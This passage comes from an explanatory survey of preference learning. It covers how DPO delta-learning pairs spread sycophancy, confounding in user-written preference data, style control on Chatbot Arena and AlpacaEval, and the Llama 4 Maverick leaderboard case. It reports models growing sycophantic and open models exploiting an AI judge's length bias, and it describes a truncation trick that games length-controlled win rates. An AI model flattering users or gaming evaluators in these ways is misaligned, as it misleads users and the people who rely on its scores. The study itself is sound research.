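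Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer's source can matter more than its content. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the score that best predicts the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing the answer and the second's. If Qwen3-32B is the first model, an answer it is three times more likely to write than the second model scores log 3, or about 1.1 points, whatever the answer's quality. The policy therefore learns to resemble the first model and differ from the second, and this can include habits that never appear in the pairs.

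Blank and colleagues tested this idea by training 15 policies, each on answers from a different pair of models in the same family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy rates. But larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so the ratio also reflects differences in size and ability, which the experiment does not separate from sycophancy. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Six other training methods that use this contrast raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

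The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy, but this did not reduce it. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal must be spread thinly across the whole dataset. Changing which models write the answers works better. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from the answers of 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset. The researchers suggest drawing both answers in a pair from models that are about equally sycophantic. Their evidence covers policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

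### How much preference training adds

Models can become sycophantic before preference training, which in some models adds almost nothing. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models. After fine-tuning on sample answers but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of fine-tuning data matters more than users' preferences. But other language models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of that data, so people's preferences may have contributed indirectly.

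OLMo 3 had very different results in the two studies. In the test by Yang and colleagues that most resembles the one with objections, the rate at which it gave in rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. That test uses increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with tailored justifications and citations, and a model that already gives in to most of them has less room to get worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviors. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models. Those trained only to predict text already leaned toward an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and leaned further if that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user simply objected to it. Every model with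 further training gave in to objections more often. In the Tülu 3 series, models gave in most after fine-tuning on sample answers, and DPO reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at each stage, including DPO. Blank and colleagues also found that DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose preference pairs came from a pool of models, but sycophancy more than doubled when they replaced the answers in those pairs with delta-learning ones.

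### Whether a label that rewards agreement is wrong

Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution rather than a failure of reward modeling. If people do favor answers that agree with them, a reward model that reproduces this bias represents their preferences accurately.

Some of the labels are nevertheless mistakes by the annotators' own standards. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to identify factual errors, and the crowdworkers overlooked them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the crowdworkers who chose a persuasive falsehood had no stake in the belief, and many would presumably have chosen differently if they had been allowed to look it up. The cyclist's choice of the answer that praises the oil accurately records her reaction, but not her interest in having brakes that work. The remedy for such labels is better-informed judges, like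 the annotators who used search engines to check pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2.

Raters would keep some other labels even after checking the facts. A person who has just been turned down for a job may want encouragement while knowing that it is more positive than the facts warrant. A developer who trains that preference away is overruling the user, and needs a reason beyond accuracy. OpenAI's reason was that people's reactions to single answers are a poor guide to what serves them over time, which is still an appeal to what users want, measured later.

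The value of agreement also depends on whether the user is right, so a correction can't subtract a fixed amount for it. In OLMo 3's pairs where only one answer endorsed the premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time when the premise was true and 10.6% when it was false. A uniform penalty on agreement would therefore punish a policy for confirming a user's correct claims. Penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong avoids this, but a system that can reliably identify those cases could already reward the correct answer directly.

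The labels in the delta-learning pairs record which model wrote each answer. Nobody compared the answers, so the labels contain no human preference for agreement, whether accurate or mistaken. The policy learned to be more like the model that wrote the answers labeled as chosen.

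## Users who write the prompts and then judge the answers

Chat services often ask users to compare two answers to a question they just typed. A user's traits, such as a hobbyist's patience, can then affect both the answers she sees and the one she picks, which makes these traits confounders in the strict sense. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) work out when one can still infer from such data what people in general prefer, and they test reward models on data where this is difficult.

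### A comparison as an experiment

In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so researchers see one outcome per patient and have to infer the other. Preference data can be described in the same terms. The treatment is a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and the outcome is the label, which is 1 if the person picks y and 0 if she picks y′. L(x; y, y′) is the label a person would give to that prompt and those answers. Everyone has a potential label for every combination of texts, but a dataset contains labels only for the combinations that people saw. The capital letters X, Y, Y′ and L stand for the prompt and answers a person actually saw and the label she gave.

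A developer wants the average of L(x; y, y′) over the whole population, which is the share of people who would pick y. Three conditions allow her to read this share off the data:

- *Consistency*, or L = L(X; Y, Y′). The recorded label is the one the person would give to that combination, whatever else she has judged.
- *Unconfoundedness*, or L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′). The people who saw a combination would judge it no differently, on average, from those who did not.
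- *Positivity*, or 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1. Every combination has some chance of appearing.

If all three hold, then

average of L(x; y, y′) over everyone = average of L among those who saw x, y and y′

Positivity guarantees that, with enough data, at least one person saw the combination. Unconfoundedness means the people who saw it are representative, and consistency means their recorded labels are the right ones to average. That average is the share who preferred one answer over the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts it into a difference in reward.

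### Experts who ask niche questions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do. In an illustration with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 users are experts, the other 800 are laypeople, and each user asks one question. A niche question gets one technical answer and one plain one, while an everyday question gets two plain answers.

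| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 800 |
| Users who ask a niche question | 100 | 40 |
| Chance of picking the technical answer | 80% | 30% |
| Wins for the technical answer | 80 | 12 |

The technical answer wins 92 of the 140 comparisons, or 66%. A reward model with jargon as its only feature therefore gives jargon a bonus of 0.65 points. If all 1,000 users had judged such a pair, the technical answer would have won only 40% of the time, and jargon would have received a penalty of 0.41 points. The pooled model rewards jargon for every user because experts, a fifth of the users, made 71% of the comparisons that involved it.

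A real reward model also reads the prompt, so it could learn to reward jargon only on niche questions. If the system samples answers regardless of who is asking, 66% is the correct average for the people who ask niche questions, as long as the mix of people stays the same. The model goes wrong when it extrapolates to everyday questions, for which it has no comparisons involving jargon, or when more laypeople start asking niche questions, perhaps after a diagnosis.

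If the dataset records who is an expert, the developer can adjust for expertise by calculating the win rate within each group and weighting it by the group's share of the population, which gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. Unconfoundedness and positivity then have to hold within each group, and the within-group version of positivity is called *overlap*. The 30% comes from only 40 laypeople. If no layperson had asked a niche question, no adjustment could have recovered that figure.

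Real users differ in what they ask. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, sorted participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, region, ethnicity and religion predicted the topic. After they controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for instance. But 84% of the clusters of similar prompts came from groups of participants at least as diverse as a random draw, so prompts overlapped considerably across demographic groups.

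There is less evidence about experts. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians submitted their own queries and recorded 1,571 preferences. Those who explained their choices mentioned detail most often, then accuracy. Length alone did not significantly explain the clinicians' preferences. Testing the jargon example would also require laypeople to judge the same answers.

### Features in place of texts

Positivity cannot hold for whole texts in practice, because most pairs of answers are shown only once, to one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text affects the reward only through a limited set of *latent features*, which are unrecorded, so the model has to learn them. They include features of the prompt, such as its topic or task, and features of the answer, such as its correctness or length. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of features, and a model can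 predict the label of a new pair from old pairs with the same features.

This weaker condition fails when two features always change together. Suppose complete answers are always long, so in every pair the differences in completeness and length are the same number, d. With weight a on completeness and b on length, the score gap is ad + bd = (a + b)d, so weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these weights, but a pair with a short, complete answer would.

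If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the informative pairs are scarce. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the two features favor different answers is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is 50% with no correlation and 14% with a correlation of 0.9.

Combinations can also be missing because language models rarely write them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned toward traditional values, although many of the people they surveyed preferred such answers. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Rewriting existing answers can also create missing combinations.

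The prompt's features matter because the effect of an answer's features can depend on the task. A prompt feature that adds the same amount to both answers' rewards cancels when they are compared, but the value of conciseness varies with the task. Suppose an answer loses points equal to the squared distance between its conciseness and the ideal level, which on an invented scale is 8 for a summary and 4 for a story. Raising conciseness from 4 to 8 then improves a summary by 16 points and worsens a story by 16. A model that ignores the task would average these two effects and misjudge both kinds of answer.

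Votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, show a milder version of this. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time on an average prompt. The estimate rises to 66% on prompts one standard deviation higher on one of their three summary scores.

### Training with limited overlap

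Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following to measure how scarce combinations affect a reward model. In each pair, they labeled the answer with the higher value of ¼ truthfulness + ¾ instruction-following as preferred. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the differences in the two scores. The reward models were small networks that received a numerical summary of each text from Llama 3 8B, but not the scores. They were tested on one set with the same correlation as the training data and another containing only pairs in which the two scores favored different answers.

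| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy when the scores conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows in ordinary test accuracy. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback data is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would face. Some of the gap isn't due to training, since even the model trained without correlation loses almost 5 points on conflicting pairs. Those pairs are probably harder because the two scores partly offset each other, which leaves a smaller difference in reward. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is almost 10 points.

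Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the decline to the shortage of informative pairs, which a larger dataset would relieve. But they did not vary the size of the dataset, and the networks had to infer both scores from text. When a model measures one feature imperfectly, a correlated feature gains weight no matter how many pairs there are, so more data might help less than they expect.

### When the user's objective goes with the prompt

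Their other experiment uses Anthropic's preference data, which has two halves. In one, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful answer, and the data mark the less harmful one as preferred. The objective was therefore correlated with both the kind of prompt and the label. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for each half based on the other half's objective, which made it possible to vary how much the two objectives' prompts overlapped.

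Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the prompt type matched the objective in 50% to 100% of cases. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% there is no overlap. They compared three reward models:

- The *base* model receives the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The *multihead* model computes one shared set of features from the text and passes it to a separate scoring layer for each objective.
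- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared features. Training adjusts the features so that the guess fails, which should remove information about the prompt type that is irrelevant to the reward.

The table gives accuracy on mismatched test pairs, such as a provocation judged for helpfulness.

| Matched pairs in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
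|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helps most when overlap is limited but not absent. Without overlap, it does slightly worse than the base model. Accuracy on matched test pairs, however, rises as overlap disappears, from 66.3% to 68.4% for the adversarial model. A developer who tested only on those pairs would therefore think the most confounded data were the best.

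Removing information about the prompt could discard something useful, because judging whether an answer is harmless depends partly on whether the request is dangerous. The experiment shows no sign of this on matched pairs, where the adversarial model is at least as accurate as the others.

All three models receive the objective behind every label during training, and they also need the objective to score a new answer. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can adjust for a recorded confounder. A chat service rarely knows whether a user is an expert, is patient, or is testing the system. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons, or inferring their objectives from demographics and past conversations, but the accuracy of the inference would then limit the adjustment.

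### Disagreement without confounding

If a service showed everyone prompts chosen at random, expertise would still affect which answers people pick, but not which texts they see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Hidden context confounds only if it also influences which texts people see.

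They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose asking is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and minus 1 point to the rest, who find it annoying (the points are invented). Asking adds 1.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns not to ask. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

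The Borda count also depends on which other answers are available. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, although three of the five prefer blue to red. Without green, blue would win. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the resulting loss in average utility depends on how the pairs are sampled. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently and the policy has to stay close to its starting point, the loss has no upper bound.

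To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, and measure how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpful half of the Anthropic data, 77% for the harmless half, and 53% for the two combined. The drop is a correct sign that something is missing from the text, but it can't be used to distinguish disagreement from confounding, because the halves differ in both their prompts and their objectives.

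The same difficulty affects *Personalized Benchmarking*, in which Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with a Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts the scores a little after every vote. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

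The figure of 0.04 is weak evidence of different tastes. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and users submitted an average of 59 unique queries, so many of the individual rankings must be very noisy. Bradley-Terry estimates are especially unstable with few votes, which may explain why the same votes produce such different correlations. Users also wrote their own prompts, and someone who asks only about code will rank models by their coding even if her tastes match everyone else's. Gârbacea and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

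Fradkin and colleagues estimate how widely tastes vary across users instead of ranking models for each user. They use 115,396 Arena votes and hold an AI judge's accuracy scores fixed. The average user slightly favors answers with tables, but 42% of users prefer the same answer without one, and 46% dislike emojis. Arena assigns models at random, so users' tastes don't affect which models answer. But users choose their own prompts, so the estimates assume that tastes are unrelated to what people ask, which is false in the example of the medical experts.

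### Randomizing the prompts

A developer could pool all the prompts and give each annotator a random selection. Experts and laypeople would then judge questions from the same pool, so the prompts they judge would no longer depend on who they are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomized allocation across a representative population the gold standard. Randomization would not separate length from completeness if longer answers were still more complete, and it would not settle disagreements.

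Randomizing also changes whose preferences the data measure. In the invented example, it lowers the technical answer's win rate on niche questions from 66% to 40%. The lower rate is correct for the whole population, but it understates how often the people who ask those questions prefer the technical answer, because most of them are experts. The developer therefore still has to record who is an expert. With experts and non-experts both well represented on every kind of question, she can then reweight the labels to match whoever uses the system.

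Reassigning prompts to other annotators may make the judgments worse. A layperson who receives a question about drug interactions may not be able to tell which answer is right, and an annotator who did not write a question does not know what its author needed. Reassigned prompts also generally require paid annotators, whereas users judge answers to their own questions while using a chatbot. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour for their Community Alignment dataset. They had at least ten people judge answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which reveals disagreement directly, but the same number of judgments could have covered ten times as many prompts. They also let annotators write their own prompts, because a fixed list covers real use less well.

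Partial randomization may provide some of the benefit. In the experiment with Anthropic's data, increasing the share of mismatched training pairs from zero to 10% raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched test pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%. The base model's accuracy rose by only one percentage point with the same data and the same information about objectives.

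## Controlling for style in Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval rankings

Randomizing prompts is only possible before people vote, so anyone working with existing votes has to adjust for spurious features statistically. Public leaderboards are the easiest place to see how this works. A leaderboard uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but gives each language model one overall score instead of scoring each answer. Its operators can add answer length to the regression as a separate term and rank the models by their length-adjusted scores.

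### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has offered an adjustment called *style control* since August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a blog post from the group that then ran the site, explains the method. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and fits

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

to all the votes. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

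Each z is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of Markdown headers, lists or bold elements. The same four coefficients γ apply to every vote, and the models' ranks depend only on β.

The differences are relative. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature to make the coefficients comparable.

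Suppose a verbose model always writes 300 tokens where a concise one writes 150, and this difference equals 1 after rescaling. If the verbose model wins 55% of the time, a regression without a length term estimates its strength as 0.20 higher than the concise model's. LMSYS's fitted length coefficient is 0.249, so between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of the time. Adding the length term changes the verbose model's lead to 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so it ranks below the concise model, with a predicted win rate of 49% at equal length.

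Votes between these two models could not have produced the coefficient on their own, because one model's answers are always twice as long. The coefficient comes mainly from models whose relative lengths vary from prompt to prompt, so it does not rise just because strong models tend to write more. In a separate analysis of about 98,000 Arena votes, Andy Liu (2026) fitted a regression on style features alone, with no term for model strength. The coefficient for word count dropped from 0.58 to 0.14 in close matchups, where the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points.

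The table gives LMSYS's coefficients for three versions of the regression.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

Length matters most of the style features. When LMSYS left it out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A feature's coefficient therefore also includes the effects of any correlated features that the regression omits.

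| Rank on all prompts | Unadjusted | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Small models with an elaborate style fell furthest. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini dropped from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to tie for 1st. How far a model moves depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients. Claude 3 Opus gained much more from controlling for Markdown than from controlling for length, presumably because it formatted its answers less than its rivals did.

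### Tone, emojis and the current default

In April 2025 the site's operators, by then called LMArena, added emojis and tone to the regression. Their *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, neutral tone −0.026 and negative tone −0.043. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, so emojis barely affected votes once the other features were held fixed. Grok 3 fell in the adjusted ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

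Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure does not adjust for length or for which models wrote in which tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that some users had asked for negative answers with prompts such as "Roast me", for which a harsh tone is part of a good answer.

The text leaderboard now shows the style-controlled ranking by default, according to a late October 2026 entry on LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Style coefficients estimated for one use may not apply to another. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the unadjusted ranking because style affected votes differently there.

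In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to correct for how it collected some of the votes. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, users favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. An answer's position and the source of the earlier turns are not part of its content, so adjusting for them is unlikely to remove real differences in quality. Adjusting for length is riskier, because adding a useful step to an answer also makes it longer.

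### The Llama 4 Maverick variant

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena. The downloadable Maverick model was a different version. On April 8, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review.

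In Chatbot Arena comparisons, the experimental version of Llama 4 consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It ranked second without style control and fifth with it. LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena had not specifically forbidden customized models, and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental". But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model providers, and updated the policy.

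Style control moved the experimental version by only three places, while 30 places separated the two versions. Ranks can exaggerate such gaps because, as The Decoder notes, neighboring models often differ only marginally in score. The two versions may also have differed in substance. Even so, a regression can adjust only for the features its operators thought to include. The experimental version was also among the models that fell in the ranking when tone and emojis were added to the regression. Developers that can enter many models may have a further advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that greater exposure to the Arena may help them select a better model or adapt to its users' prompts. Either could reward features that the regression does not yet include.

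### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers with baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The creators randomized the order of the two answers but at first did not control for length, because people showed similar biases in the data they analyzed. Dubois and colleagues write that this became a problem once AlpacaEval was used as a leaderboard, because models could exploit the AI judge's biases to an extent that probably would not have worked on people.

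Their correction answers a counterfactual question: what would the win rate be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's? They predict the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x with a generalized linear model, in this case a logistic regression:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x)

The first difference measures overall strength. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh flattens out, additional length matters less and less. The last term lets a model's performance relative to the baseline vary with the instruction's difficulty, h_x.

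"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" estimates each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models, then fits the remaining parameters for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of older ones. It calculates the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself.

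To test the correction, they asked the same models either to be as concise as possible while including all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell lists the unadjusted win rate, then the length-controlled one.

| | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
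| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

Without the adjustment, one sentence in the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. The adjustment removes most of that effect. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a concise answer can leave out content that deserves credit.

On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. A Mistral model that used DPO and best-of-16 selection, and whose answers were more than twice as long, fell 8. The biggest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

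Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after AlpacaEval was adjusted for length. This increase, measured in 2024, is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The Arena did not yet offer style control, so its rankings still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The adjustment probably helped because length affected AlpacaEval more than the Arena. The higher correlation is therefore evidence that the AI judge's ranking gave length too much weight, but it does not show that a ranking based on people's votes should ignore length.

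Length control also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut each of a model's answers to a few characters unless it is good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Cutting GPT-4's answers this way gave a win rate of 3.7% before length control and 25.9% after. The researchers then added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, was harder to exploit this way but correlated slightly less with the Arena (0.96).

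### What holding length fixed removes

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that unmeasured factors may affect both length and quality. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes an answer to a puzzle longer and more likely to be correct. Terms for each model's overall strength don't solve this, because the same model reasons at length on some prompts and not on others, so the length coefficient includes part of the effect of correctness.

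An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose one unit of extra text adds 0.05 to an answer's log-odds of winning because voters like length, and another 0.40 if the text is useful. If half of the extra text on the leaderboard is useful and half is padding, the length coefficient is about 0.25, almost the same as LMSYS's. Suppose also that two models each write one unit more than a terse rival. One adds useful text, the other adds padding, and the three are otherwise equal.

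| Lead over the terse model | Useful text | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| From content alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Unadjusted | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| One length coefficient for all models, as on the Arena | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| A separate coefficient for each model, as on AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 |

The Arena's method halves the useful model's deserved lead and ranks the padded answers below equally good short ones. AlpacaEval's method correctly ranks the padded and short answers equally, but it removes the useful model's entire lead. That model's longer answers win because they contain more, but the regression attributes their whole advantage to length. In this example, the unadjusted ranking is closest to the truth.

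If extra text were always padding and voters liked it by 0.25 per unit, the Arena's coefficient would be the same and its adjusted ranking would be exactly right. The votes and lengths alone cannot distinguish the two cases. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, which would at least prevent the prompt from determining both an answer's style and its quality.

Comparing evenly matched models also does not show whether style itself decides the winner. In Liu's close matchups, predictions from the models' overall win rates ranked a random win above a random loss 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while predictions from style features did so 58.5% of the time. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. But two models of equal overall strength still differ on individual prompts, and the better answer to a prompt may also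 be the longer or more clearly organized one.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model. Its Bradley-Terry regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time, and for which model the user was already talking to. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

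| Rank on Showdown | Unadjusted | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from controlling for length. OpenAI's o3 gained from controlling for Markdown because it often returned text without it.

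Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but adds that unmeasured factors could be responsible. One such factor could be thinking. Claude models that reason before answering take longer, and Scale AI found that they beat their non-thinking versions on difficult prompts. If the wait is longer because the model is working out a better answer, controlling for loading time removes some of the benefit of thinking. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh with only the loading-time control, but only to third with all three controls.

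### Should a ranking count users' taste for style?

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of style would not settle whether to remove it. A preference ranking is supposed to measure what people prefer, and people read whole answers, including the layout and tone. LMSYS accepts that how a model says something matters for human preference, as well as what it says. On this view, the adjusted ranking describes an artificial situation, because nobody uses a chatbot whose answers always match a competitor's in length and formatting.

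Dubois and colleagues reply that a leaderboard result depends on the instructions each model received as well as on the models themselves, although readers usually take it as a comparison of models. A user who wants more detail can ask for it in one sentence, as the researchers did with GPT-4 Turbo, but no such sentence will give a weak model the knowledge of a strong one. An unadjusted ranking therefore partly compares default settings that users can change.

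Another reason to control for style is that developers have an incentive to tune their models for leaderboards. Like training a policy against a reward model, this tuning can add length and formatting without adding information, which makes style a worse guide to content.

These replies justify discounting style that a model can add without improving the answer, but a length coefficient also discounts the extra steps that make a thorough answer long, which the replies don't justify. They also matter less to someone who never changes a chatbot's default style, and the unadjusted ranking may be more useful to that person. Arena can publish both rankings and let readers choose, but a reward model has to give each answer a single score, so its developer must decide how much of the effect of length to remove before using the model to train a policy.

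## Testing reward models with rewritten answers

A reward model can score any text, whereas a leaderboard's operators have only the answers people voted on. The reward model's developer can therefore change one feature of an answer and measure how much the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested models this way for five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

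Comparing the scores of existing answers would not separate the effects of these features. Suppose answers with jargon score a point higher on average than those without it. The answers with jargon may also be longer, more accurate and better organized, and the reward model could be responding to any of these. As with the leaderboards, a regression can adjust only for the features it includes.

### Rewriting an answer twice

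One test is to have a language model remove a feature such as jargon from an answer and compare the rewrite with the original, but language models also change things they should leave alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when not instructed to. They therefore have it rewrite the rewrite, putting the feature back, and compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original.

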